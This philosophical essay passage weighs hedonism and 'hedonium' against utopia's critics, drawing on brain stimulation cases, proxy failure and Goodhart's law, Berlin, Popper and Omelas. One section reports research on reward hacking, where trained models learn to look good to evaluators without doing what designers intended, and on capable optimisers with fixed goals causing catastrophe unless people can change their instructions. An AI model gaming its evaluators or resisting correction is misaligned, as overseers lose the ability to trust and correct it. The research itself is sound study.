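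The risk may depend on which part of the brain is stimulated. Schlaepfer told Frank that he had never seen even mild mania in patients whom his team stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, another part of the reward system. At worst, he said, they felt as if they had drunk too much coffee. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who treats depression by stimulating a different area, is warier of targeting the reward system. She expects that people with electrodes there will demand more and more current. Her own aim is to bring patients from "minus 10 to 0" and leave the rest to them.

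A mood that depends on electrical stimulation can also disappear when the stimulation stops. New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) broadcast a session in which a patient named Megan felt better after her doctor raised the setting on her device. He feared mania and began to lower it by a notch, and the device briefly switched off. Megan started crying and begged him not to do it.

### A happy life with almost no pain

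Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, had a hand operation at 66 that is normally very painful, and needed only paracetamol afterwards. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues investigated why in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019). She had broken a wrist without pain, and often noticed that she had burned herself only when she smelled her flesh burning. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored 0 on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

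The researchers found that she had two genetic changes affecting FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Her blood contained 70 percent more anandamide than the blood of four people they tested for comparison, and about three times as much of two related substances. One of the changes is a missing stretch of DNA near the gene for the enzyme. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) removed the same stretch from one copy of the chromosome in human cells, and the gene's activity fell by about half.

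Cameron's mood hasn't led to the losses that Portenoy's patient suffered. She is married, has two children, and struck the researchers as talkative, happy and optimistic. Her condition does have drawbacks. Her hip joint had degenerated severely without hurting, and she often forgets words mid-sentence or where she put her keys.

The questionnaires measure distress, so her score of 0 means that she reported no symptoms, which is compatible with ordinary contentment as well as great joy. Her case may therefore be better evidence about the removal of suffering than about very high pleasure. She was also 66 when doctors noticed her condition, and someone with the same genes who had died young of an unnoticed injury would never have come to their attention. Still, her life shows how little pain and fear a person may need to live well with others. It gives some support to the philosopher David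 Pearce's hope that people could live by gradients of wellbeing instead of by pleasure and pain.

### Getting used to good fortune

Most people who become happier later return towards their earlier level of happiness, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than people who hadn't won, and got less enjoyment from everyday things such as talking with a friend. Adaptation isn't always complete, though. A much larger Swedish study, which Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published in 2020, found that big winners were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, although the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller.

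Opponent-process theory, which comes from research on drugs, is one explanation of adaptation. As Robinson and Berridge describe it, the brain responds to each burst of pleasure with an unpleasant reaction that restores the balance. With repetition the reaction becomes stronger and lasts longer, so the drug gives less pleasure and stopping it feels worse. Robinson and Berridge doubt that this is the main cause of addiction, because many people relapse long after the bad feelings have gone. The theory could explain why Portenoy's patient kept trying to increase the current, since she may have been getting less pleasure from the old setting, but she may also have come to want the stimulation more.

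If all pleasure faded like this, a future of constant bliss would be impossible for beings like us. Cameron's case suggests that the level people return to depends partly on chemistry and can stay very high for a lifetime. An engineer who could raise that level could keep people happy without repeatedly giving them new good fortune.

### What gets crowded out

Portenoy's patient neglected her family and Cameron didn't, perhaps less because of how much pleasure each felt than because of how each got it. Portenoy's patient had to keep turning a dial, which took time away from her children. Cameron's good mood doesn't depend on what she does. The German patient's current was also constant, and he couldn't adjust it himself, so a dial wouldn't have kept him from other things even if Synofzik had turned the current up.

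This suggests that craving crowds out the rest of life more than pleasure does. But the evidence comes from a handful of patients with different illnesses and electrodes in different places, and none of them spent years at 10 out of 10. It also concerns brains in which evolution has tied pleasure to food, sex and company. A mind designed from scratch might have no craving or adaptation, or it might have forms of both that no neurologist has seen.

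Even a perfect experiment would not settle whether pleasure is the only thing that matters for its own sake. Suppose an implant gave a man forty years of calm, unmistakable bliss, and he gradually stopped calling his daughter, who was just as happy with an implant of her own. His doctors could record his mood every hour and count the calls. A hedonist would see nothing wrong in these records, while someone who thinks love matters for its own sake would see that both had lost something.

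## What happens when one measure is pushed hard

Doctors can't observe a patient's happiness directly, so they ask for a rating from 1 to 10. Schools use test scores in a similar way, and governments use GDP. These measures, or proxies, are useful because they usually rise and fall with what people care about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses "proxy failure" for cases where maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

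A small example shows how a reliable measure can fail. Suppose that five towns have budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units, and each spends half on comfort and half on places where people can meet. If the value of living in a town is

√comfort + √company,

then a town with more comfort is always a better place to live. The mayor of the richest town notices this and spends all 50 units on comfort. Comfort doubles from 25 to 50, but value falls from 10 to about 7.1, which is less than people enjoy in the town with a budget of 30. Comfort had tracked value because richer towns had more of everything. The mayor raised it by taking money away from company.

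Even when scoring high on a measure requires no sacrifice, the top scorer is seldom the best at what the measure stands for. Arm strength and grip strength go together, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. If the two follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, people four standard deviations above average in arm strength will average 3.6 standard deviations above average in grip strength. About one person in 32,000 has arms that strong, and about one in 6,000 has a grip that strong. This kind of failure does little harm, because choosing people by arm strength would still select people with extraordinary grips.

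The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that our different ideas of happiness lead to the same judgment in easy cases but to different judgments about who is happiest. Scandinavian countries score highest when people rate their lives from the worst possible to the best, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, and children learn the word "happy" from easy cases like these. But those cases don't settle whether a satisfied Finn is happier than a cheerful Costa Rican.

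*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning conflict everywhere, not only at the extremes, because the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal. That seems too strong, since the prisoner probably has less of both than the millionaire. Where the two do conflict, positive emotion is a poor guide to a good life even at moderate levels.

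Alexander finds a much larger divergence between moral theories. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But he says that utilitarianism, taken far enough, implies that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality implies that we should spend eternity in giant jewelled cubes, singing songs of praise. Neither side would think the other's ideal was nearly as good as its own. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stations and then run to opposite ends of the map.

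If Alexander is right, hedonism's good advice in ordinary life is weak evidence for hedonium, because rival theories give much the same advice. The rivals' good advice is equally weak evidence for what they recommend at their own extremes. Alexander adds that this is a problem for people like him, who think morality depends on human attitudes, and that anyone who believes in moral facts can simply do what is right. But believers in moral facts would still have to find out which theory is right, and they couldn't learn that from the ordinary cases where the theories agree.

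### Spruce in straight rows

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes the best-known historical case. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests, so they learned to calculate how much timber a forest would yield. Foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. They cleared the undergrowth to make the trees easier to count and cut. Peasants lost grazing, fodder, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the calculations.

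The first plantings grew very well. Scott quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that the trouble took about a century to show clearly, and that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly cut production by 20 to 30 percent. According to Scott, the first generation had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up.

The yield figures are less certain than retellings suggest. Plochmann's estimate concerned pure spruce, not German forestry as a whole. In the 1920s the forester Eilhard Wiedemann reported poor growth in later plantings in Saxony, but Julian Evans, who reviewed the evidence in the 1990s, attributed this mainly to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Evans also noted that young spruce in Saxony and Thuringia was growing faster than comparable stands had 50 or 100 years earlier. Nitrogen from polluted air and longer growing seasons probably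 explain part of that growth, so it doesn't prove that monocultures are harmless to the soil. Grazing and the gathering of leaf litter had also already impoverished the land under many plantations, so the foresters there didn't start with rich soil.

The evidence that single-species forests are vulnerable is stronger. Since 2018, drought and bark beetles have killed spruce across hundreds of thousands of hectares in Germany.

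Scott's story contains two different failures. The peasants' losses show that timber wasn't the only thing of value in the forest. A decline in later harvests, where it happened, shows only that the foresters didn't plan far enough ahead. Someone who cared only about timber, but over five centuries, would regret that decline as much as anyone. Likewise, a hedonist can object to a policy that produces a burst of pleasure and then ruins the conditions for more.

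### A future that leaves one thing out

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile, meaning that losing a single part of what people care about could make the whole future worthless. The same can happen in Forethought's model, which multiplies several factors together. A mind with almost all human values but no dislike of repetition might find one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, without caring whether they were about anything real, would become its own experience machine. A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

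Repeating one experience is close to what the total view recommends, so this example can't persuade someone who accepts that view. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, would accept endless repetition or life in experience machines.

The researcher Katja Grace doubts that small errors would be so destructive. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples leave out something enormous, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils, whereas a computer that has learned from many pictures of faces makes subtler mistakes. A future shaped by slightly wrong values might still be a utopia, in her view, though not the best one. She also thinks the danger depends on whether a system with those values takes control suddenly, because otherwise people could keep correcting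 it.

Grace is right about errors that are small everywhere. If a measure never differs from true value by more than *ε* in any possible future, then the future with the highest score is at most 2*ε* worse than the best one, because the measure can overrate the former by at most *ε* and underrate the latter by at most *ε*.

A measure that is accurate almost everywhere is much less reassuring. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer that controls two railway switches.

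| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The computer is exactly right about three of the four settings, but it will still choose the crash. In a world with continuously many states, the same thing can happen however rare the errors are. A measure could match people's values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst state, and rank that state highest. Cross and colleagues prove that such measures exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. They describe the measure in their proof as not particularly natural.

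Grace's face example depends on which images a learned measure gets wrong. The measure may recognise ordinary faces well, but when researchers adjust an image to activate parts of a neural network as strongly as possible, without other constraints, they often get noise. Similarly, a measure that recognises happy lives well among those people actually lead could give its highest score to something that isn't a life.

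### Whether other people's ideals are any safer

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Yudkowsky's argument, two scoring rules can agree closely on the options that people usually face. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, and there the two rules may no longer be related. If they aren't, the option that scores highest on the wrong rule is, as far as anyone can tell, no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because someone would still have to explain when and why the relation breaks down.

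The argument also applies to people. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have similar brains and often similar habits of thought. Given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experience is the most pleasant, and each could regard a universe filled with the other's choice as a waste. An egoist wants good things for himself, so even two egoists with identical personalities could want incompatible futures. The argument might even apply to a person and their later self, since reading a book or falling in love can change what someone values.

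One reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still believes that a great many people, given such power, would make a future far better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of what an AI with a worthless goal might produce.

The example of the two classical utilitarians suggests why he may be right. If one kind of hedonium contains 95 percent as much pleasure as the other, each utilitarian should see the other's universe as 95 percent as good as their own. The other's universe would be a disaster only if it lacked something essential, as when Bostrom's imaginary AI replaces experience with a table of stored answers. So it matters more whether each side's ideal still contains what the other cares about than whether their considered values diverge. The ideals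 of bliss and emptiness fail that test, but many human ideals would probably pass it.

### When a neglected good has no floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about when leaving something out is disastrous. Neth illustrates their model with two goods, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), whose true value is *x* + *y*. Resources limit them to combinations where

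2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20,

and neither can fall below 0. The best combination has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 units of each, but slightly better than starting with 2.

Now suppose beauty can be negative, because places can be hideous. If its lowest level is −10, the maximiser reduces beauty to −10, which raises happiness from 4.25 to about 4.32 and lowers the total to −5.7. If the lowest level is −1,000, the total falls to about −996, while happiness rises further by an amount too small to notice.

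The general theorem makes these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- Every attribute uses up limited resources, so at some point people can increase one only by reducing another.
- The proxy rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one.
- An optimiser pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- Apart from the lowest levels, going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any standard one cares to name. (Mathematically, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set.)

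Under these conditions, for any level of utility, however terrible, the optimiser will end up below it if the lowest possible level of an ignored attribute is low enough. This is because, as long as some of the ignored attribute remains, the optimiser can give up a little of it and use the resources to raise the proxy.

Neth thinks the last assumption is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem predicts a loss only when the lowest levels are low enough. In the example that starts with 2 units of each good, the floor at 0 prevents any loss. It is too strong because it excludes every theory that limits how bad things can get, and proxies can fail on those theories as well. If we put the true value *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, the best state still has 3.32 of each good, and maximising happiness still removes all the beauty. On Neth's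 own account, maximising a proxy will lead away from the best states if they contain some of what the proxy ignores. The loss may be small, and the model doesn't show how quickly it would come.

Including every attribute in the proxy doesn't solve the problem if the weights are wrong. Suppose we can have at most 10 units of two goods in total, people value the first twice as much as the second, and the proxy reverses the weights. The best outcome is 10 units of the first good, worth 20, but maximising the proxy leads to 10 units of the second, worth 10. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant's computer whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it could serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction entirely.

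They also find that people can tolerate more error if they regard more states as perfect. In a world with 100 states, none of them perfect, a measure that misjudges just one state can lead to the worst outcome. If 20 states are perfect, a measure must be wrong about at least 21 to lead there. This gives satiable values a practical advantage, since someone who would be fully content with many different futures has less to fear from an imperfect measure.

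Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. An optimiser could keep everything outside the proxy constant, or people could replace the proxy at regular intervals, much as Karl Popper wanted governments to reform societies step by step. With some further assumptions, combining the two leads to the best feasible state. At each stage, people would name the attributes that currently add the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the optimiser would shift resources between them. The mayor who had spent everything on comfort would move money back to company until each had 25 units. This works only if the optimiser lets people change its instructions and people notice what is missing.

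### Experiments with trained models

In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how this happens in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well with it. Gao's team used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected answers more and more strongly by a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score roughly followed

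*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward models. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back at its starting level when *d* is twice as large. Since the "true" judge was itself a model, the experiment shows one measure parting from another, not from what is good.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), larger models more often fail by learning to look good to an evaluator without doing what its designers wanted than by collapsing altogether. Strong optimisation pushes models towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its judgements are least reliable.

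Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most recorded cases of this sort have been benign and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. They argue that this would change as systems became more capable. A robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, whereas an extremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed goal defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's ability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results. The eighteenth-century foresters were limited in this way, since they couldn't plant spruce everywhere and their successors could plant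 something else.

### If pleasure is the whole of the good

In all these cases, somebody cared about more than the measure. The townspeople wanted company and the peasants wanted fodder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that several attributes matter, which a hedonist denies, so nobody can use their theorem against hedonism without first assuming that hedonism is false. If beauty matters only for the pleasure it gives, and *x* already counts all the pleasure, then the state with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty is the best one available.

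Hedonists have to worry about proxies for pleasure, as the rats' lever presses showed. If Yudkowsky's point about fragility applies to definitions of pleasure, hedonists have more reason than most people to avoid committing everything to one design. But this is a reason to doubt that we could recognise the most pleasure, and doesn't settle whether the most pleasure would be best.

A pluralist who seeks the largest weighted total of several goods is also maximising a single quantity. If the weights are correct, a future with a higher total is better by definition. Sometimes pursuing one good alone produces the largest total. In another of Neth's examples, *x* and *y* can add up to 5 at most, and true value is *x* + 2*y*. Putting everything into *y* is best, even though *x* also has value of its own.

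Maximisation itself is the problem only if no single quantity is the true good. Perhaps a good life needs both friendship and comfort, and no formula can correctly state how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. Any quantity a planner chose to maximise would then be a proxy for the good, even if it took centuries to design.

Someone who is unsure about hedonism might hedge. Suppose the mayor is 90 percent confident that only comfort matters, and thinks that otherwise comfort and company matter equally. Spending *x* of the 50 units on comfort then has an expected value of

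√*x* + 0.1 × √(50 − *x*),

which is highest when about half a unit goes to company. If value rose in direct proportion to spending, the mayor would do best to spend nothing on it. The total view does treat extra pleasure in this way, so a person who is fairly confident of that view, and who thinks that the rival goods don't level off either, could have real doubts about hedonism and still choose to build nothing but hedonium. The result also depends on how the mayor compares units of value between the two theories.

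## The objections of anti-utopian thinkers

The mayor had to choose between comfort and company because the town's budget was limited. With more money, the town could have had more of both. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some good things conflict no matter how much money people have. If he was right, no future could contain all of them in full.

That objection concerns the perfect society itself, as does the complaint that life there would be flat. Anti-utopian thinkers also object to the attempt to create such a society. They argue that nobody can know the ideal in advance, and that people who think they know it will coerce and sacrifice others for it. Someone could accept all of these arguments about the attempt and still believe that a universe of bliss would be the best outcome.

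### Liberty for wolves

Berlin explained his view in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988. As a student he had noticed that most of the great moral thinkers shared three beliefs: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and the true answers are all compatible. If they were right, anyone who had all the answers about how to live would know what a perfect life was.

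Machiavelli made Berlin doubt that the answers were compatible. Machiavelli wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic, which needed proud and forceful citizens. He didn't condemn the Christian virtues, but he said that nobody could build such a republic with them and that ruthless men would trample on anyone who practised Christian humility. The eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico gave Berlin a similar example. The Greeks of Homer's time were cruel to the weak, but they created the *Iliad*, which a kinder age could not have created.

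Berlin's argument has roughly these steps:

1. People reasonably value many things for their own sake, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy.
2. Some of these conflict because of what they are. Complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs, and a judge who gives an offender exactly what he deserves can't also let him off.
3. Anyone who says that these values would stop conflicting in a perfect world must mean something different by their names.
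4. So the idea of a world that contains every good thing in full makes no sense.

A large enough future would remove some of the conflicts on Berlin's list. He says that spontaneity is incompatible with careful planning, but a person who lived a thousand years could have centuries of each, and people on different planets could live by different values. The conflict between justice and mercy would remain, because a judge cannot give the same offender both mercy and the full penalty.

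Even so, two conflicting values can have a best compromise. Suppose a court hears 100 similar cases, gives strict justice in *j* of them and mercy in the other *m*, and the value of its record is √*j* + √*m*. The court can't give both in all 100 cases, but an even split is worth about 14.1, more than any other split.

To rule out a best compromise, Berlin would have to show that no formula of this kind is correct. He seems to believe this, since he asks how much of one value we must sacrifice to another and finds "no clear reply". Without a formula, a court that showed mercy in 50 cases might be neither better nor worse than one that did so in 60, nor exactly as good. But a court that gave 40 offenders strict justice and 40 mercy, and bungled the other 20 cases, would still be worse than one that split all 100 evenly. Several compromises would therefore be acceptable without any of them being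 best. Berlin goes a little further by saying that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering, which is a judgement about which losses are worst.

Hedonists will reject the first step, because they think liberty and mercy matter only for the pleasure they bring. Berlin's best evidence against them is that people can lose something important even when they choose well. Someone who takes the larger of two slices of the same cake has nothing to regret, but an artist who can create a masterpiece only by letting his family live in squalor loses something important whatever he chooses. A hedonist can say the loss is just the pleasure his children or audience would have had. That probably explains much of the regret, though an artist who gave up painting might still mourn a picture that hardly anyone would have enjoyed.

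### Experiments in living

In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, Popper attacked a line of reasoning that many people find obvious, which he called utopianism. On this reasoning, an action is rational only if it serves some end, so before we can act rationally in politics, we must decide what the ideal society would be like and plan how to reach it.

He thought utopian planning was self-defeating. We can learn from science how to build a plough or a bomb, but not whether to build one or which of two ideal societies to choose. The plan will also take a long time, and people's ideas will change while they carry it out. If they then pick a new goal, the steps they have already taken may lead away from it.

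Popper wanted governments to remove concrete evils rather than pursue ideal goods. They could guarantee everyone a minimum income and build hospitals and schools, while people looked for happiness by their own efforts. He argued that people agree more easily about evils, because those who suffer from poverty or disease can describe them, whereas we know ideal goods only from dreams and poetry. In another essay, Popper warned that the utilitarian principle of the greatest happiness could easily become an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship.

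Popper's advice to reduce misery is sensible for a government that doesn't know what the best society would be, but it isn't a complete account of what is good. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler whose only aim was to reduce misery should painlessly destroy the human race if he could. Popper was proposing a rule for public policy, so he could reply that human lives are valuable for other reasons, but he would then need to explain what those reasons are.

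Removing evils one at a time can also leave a society stuck. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours drove on the right. Switching a few cars at a time would not have helped. Everyone had to switch on the same morning, which took a plan with a definite end state. Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, gives the example of a doctor who ought to cut a patient open and sew up the wound, but who shouldn't make the cut if the wound won't be sewn up. Such cases are a problem for utopians too, because copying one institution from the ideal society into a society that lacks the rest may make things worse.

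John Stuart Mill was more hopeful that people could learn what a good life is. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that people's temperaments differ, so nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit whom, but a society that permits "experiments in living" will gradually find out. The Cosmos Institute essay on MacAskill's Saturation View relies on this argument. It says that MacAskill is wrong to treat variety as good in itself, and that variety matters because people discover what is worth having by living differently, arguing and changing their minds. The essay argues that what they learn is scattered among artisans, traders and families, like the knowledge behind market prices, and that no planner could collect it. It quotes Popper's remark that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", and infers that a theorist cannot rank futures whose inhabitants have yet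 to work out what they value.

The essay wrongly calls MacAskill's way of thinking historicism. Popper used that word for the belief that history follows an inevitable course, as Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) explains, and MacAskill's theory makes no such prediction. Ranking futures also takes less foresight than the essay suggests. A hedonist in 1700 didn't need to know how anaesthetics would work to say that painless surgery would make the world better. Discoveries about value are a harder problem. If people in a thousand years find something worth wanting that nobody has thought of yet, a ranking fixed today may leave it out, and a civilisation that trusted the ranking might already have used up its galaxies.

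Mill's argument also supports variety only while there is something left to learn. Suppose a civilisation tried a billion ways of living and found one that was best for everybody. Further experiments would then make people worse off and teach nothing. Mill could reply that people differ too much for this to happen, but someone who designed digital minds could make them all alike. His argument is therefore a strong reason to delay a monoculture, but a reason never to build one only if there will always be more to learn.

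One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay agreed that Malthusianism was very bad theorising, but wasn't sure that MacAskill's theory was, or that "not thinking is a better solution". The reader has a point, because the institute also ranks futures. It says that some are much better than others, and it prefers varied lives to identical ones. Its ranking is vaguer because it doesn't use a formula, but it still depends on the judgement of whoever made it.

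### The price of the omelette

Popper also thought that utopianism leads to violence. If argument can't settle which ideal is right, rival utopians will treat one another much as rival religions have done. Each group has to convert or crush the others, since its plan works only if everybody follows it. Carrying out the plan takes generations, so the planners must also use propaganda and censorship to stop people from changing their minds.

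Berlin added that people will pay any price for a final solution if they really believe in one. When the omelette is happiness for all mankind forever, no number of broken eggs seems too many. The total view lets us work out how many. By Bostrom's estimate, the stars of one supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives in each century. Suppose that a massacre of a billion people would raise the chance of one such century by one in a billion billion. The expected gain is

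10³⁸ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10²⁰ lives,

or a hundred billion times the number of victims.

Bostrom drew a peaceful conclusion from his figures, that humanity should be careful. And the total view only ranks outcomes, so a person can accept it and still hold that massacres are always wrong. Someone who thinks we should always do whatever has the best expected outcome can't hold that, and has to dispute the estimate. Berlin gives a reason to dispute it, since revolutions and wars seldom have the results people expect. But with stakes this large, his point helps only if the massacre is at least as likely to lower the chance of the good future as to raise it.

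Berlin also quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who wrote in response to the failed revolutions of 1848 that an infinitely remote end is a trap. Popper made the related point that a principle that sacrifices this generation for the next would sacrifice the next one for its successor, and so on. This is a good objection to waiting forever to drink the EverBetter Wine, or to saving everything when utility has no ceiling. It doesn't apply to every sacrifice, because the family in Ramsey's example can stop saving once it reaches Bliss.

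Events in the twentieth century lend considerable support to these warnings. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, and the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years. Both regimes promised a transformed society and treated doubters as enemies. In *The Death of Utopia Reconsidered*, the Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski (1982) argued that such results were not accidental. He defined a utopia as a final condition that people could reach by their own efforts and that would leave nothing to correct. He thought every social utopia had perfect and everlasting fraternity at its core. But free and creative people, he argued, want incompatible things, and their needs can grow without limit, so a state can only simulate perfect harmony by silencing everyone who disagrees.

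The philosopher John Gray criticised a wider range of projects as utopian. In *Black Mass* (2007) he traced modern revolutionary politics to Christian hopes for the end of history, and he counted the American attempt to bring democracy to Iraq by force as utopian too. Gray calls a project utopian if it could not succeed under any circumstances. Utopian projects therefore fail by definition, and the definition gives us no way to recognise one beforehand. Popper was more cautious, noting that many ideals once declared unrealisable were later achieved, such as institutions that keep civil peace without tyranny.

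Some historical cases fit the critics' account less well. The Oneida Community in New York State shared property and spouses from 1848 in pursuit of a sinless life, and became a company in 1881. It had no army, and its members could leave. King Leopold II's rule over the Congo probably killed millions of people, and his aim was ivory and rubber rather than a perfect society. Piecemeal reform has also harmed people. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised over 60,000 people, largely to eliminate what officials saw as a concrete evil, hereditary "feeble-mindedness".

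Power that nobody can check or escape seems to matter at least as much as ideals do, although an ideal can persuade decent people to support such power. Detailed blueprints may matter less than Popper thought. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review of Popper's work, points out that Marx believed history would create the concrete forms of the new society. The communists who took power in his name therefore had almost no plan for reaching the goal they inherited from him.

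These deaths don't show that the societies the leaders promised would have been bad. Estlund argues that a standard of justice can be correct even if people will certainly never meet it. When critics object that people will never behave as the standard requires, he answers that he never said they would. He also distinguishes what people won't do from what they can't do, using the example that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he won't. He grants that pursuing a high ideal can be disastrous, but thinks this doesn't make the ideal false. *Utopophobia as a Vocation* treats the dispute as one about the responsibilities of different professions. This seems useful, because a philosopher could be right about the ideal society but reckless to recommend it.

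Estlund's reply answers only part of Kolakowski's objection, because Kolakowski claims that perfect harmony among free people is impossible, not just unlikely. But hedonium doesn't require harmony among free people. Kolakowski thought the most consistent utopia was probably that of Dom Deschamps, an eighteenth-century French monk, in which everybody is identical and interchangeable. Such people, like the copies in a monoculture, would have no disagreements for a state to suppress. Any violence would come earlier, in getting rid of everyone else, and a civilisation that built hedonium only in empty galaxies could avoid it.

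### One child in a cellar

In real revolutions nobody can be sure that the promised society will ever arrive. In her 1973 short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, Le Guin imagines a city where it already has. The people of Omelas are happy, intelligent and free of guilt, but their happiness depends on one child, who sits naked, hungry and terrified in a locked room. If anyone washed the child or spoke a kind word to it, the city's prosperity would end that day. The citizens learn this between the ages of about eight and twelve. Most of them cry or rage and eventually accept it, but a few leave the city and never come back. Le Guin said the story was prompted by a remark by the philosopher William James, who had imagined millions of people kept happy by the torment of one lost soul. James thought we would immediately feel that accepting such a bargain was hideous.

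Suppose that ending the bargain would cause 100,000 citizens to lose 10 units of welfare each and the child to gain 10,000. On the total view, the door should stay locked, because the citizens would lose a million units and the child would gain only ten thousand. Popper held that we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness, so he would have to open the door. Since the story guarantees that the sacrifice works, readers who side with Popper must object to more than the uncertainty of grand plans.

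They may find it intolerable that the citizens know about the child, could help and choose not to, without objecting to Omelas as a place. Nearly five million children under the age of five die every year in our own world, so a person who moved here from Omelas would find far more suffering. A person could therefore think that Omelas is better than any real city and that its people must still free the child. The ones who walk away give up their share of the happiness but leave the child where it is.

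In Omelas, the city's happiness depends on the suffering of a child kept in a cellar. Hedonium would involve a similar bargain only if making it unavoidably caused some suffering. If it were pure pleasure throughout, a reader could hate the bargain in Omelas without objecting to hedonium.

### A week at Chautauqua

Le Guin's narrator doubts that readers believe in such a happy city, then describes the child and asks whether the city's people are now more credible. The narrator complains that we have learned to see happiness as rather stupid and pain as intellectual.

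In *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, which he published as John Freeman (1943), George Orwell argued that writers had never managed to describe permanent happiness. He found the Cratchit family's happiness at Christmas dinner in Dickens convincing because for once they have enough to eat. But he thought that the heavens of the great religions, the clean and scientific futures of H. G. Wells and the sensible horses in *Gulliver's Travels* attracted nobody. He compared the creators of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache.

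Orwell was mostly writing about what people can describe, or perhaps imagine. A bolder claim is that happiness itself needs contrast. In the extreme version, people feel only changes, so each day's pleasure is how much better it is than the day before. A toothache that takes someone from a level of 6 down to 2, and then clears up, produces −4 and later +4. Over any stretch of life, the total is the last day's level minus the starting level, because the changes in between cancel out. If this were true, people could never build up much pleasure, which would be a serious problem for hedonists. But it would give no reason to keep toothache in the world, because the relief only offsets the pain. And the case of Jo Cameron, who has been cheerful for decades with hardly any pain or fear, suggests that people need much less contrast than Orwell thought.

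Perhaps people need risk and struggle more than they need pain. In *Talks to Teachers on Psychology*, James (1899) described a visit to Chautauqua, a lakeside summer assembly in New York State. It had lectures, sports, a chorus of seven hundred voices and perpetually running soda fountains, but no poverty, crime or police. James went for a day and stayed for a week. When he left, he was astonished to feel relieved and to long for "something primordial and savage", even if it were as bad as a massacre. He decided that the place had been too tame because nobody there was in danger and the ideal had already been achieved.

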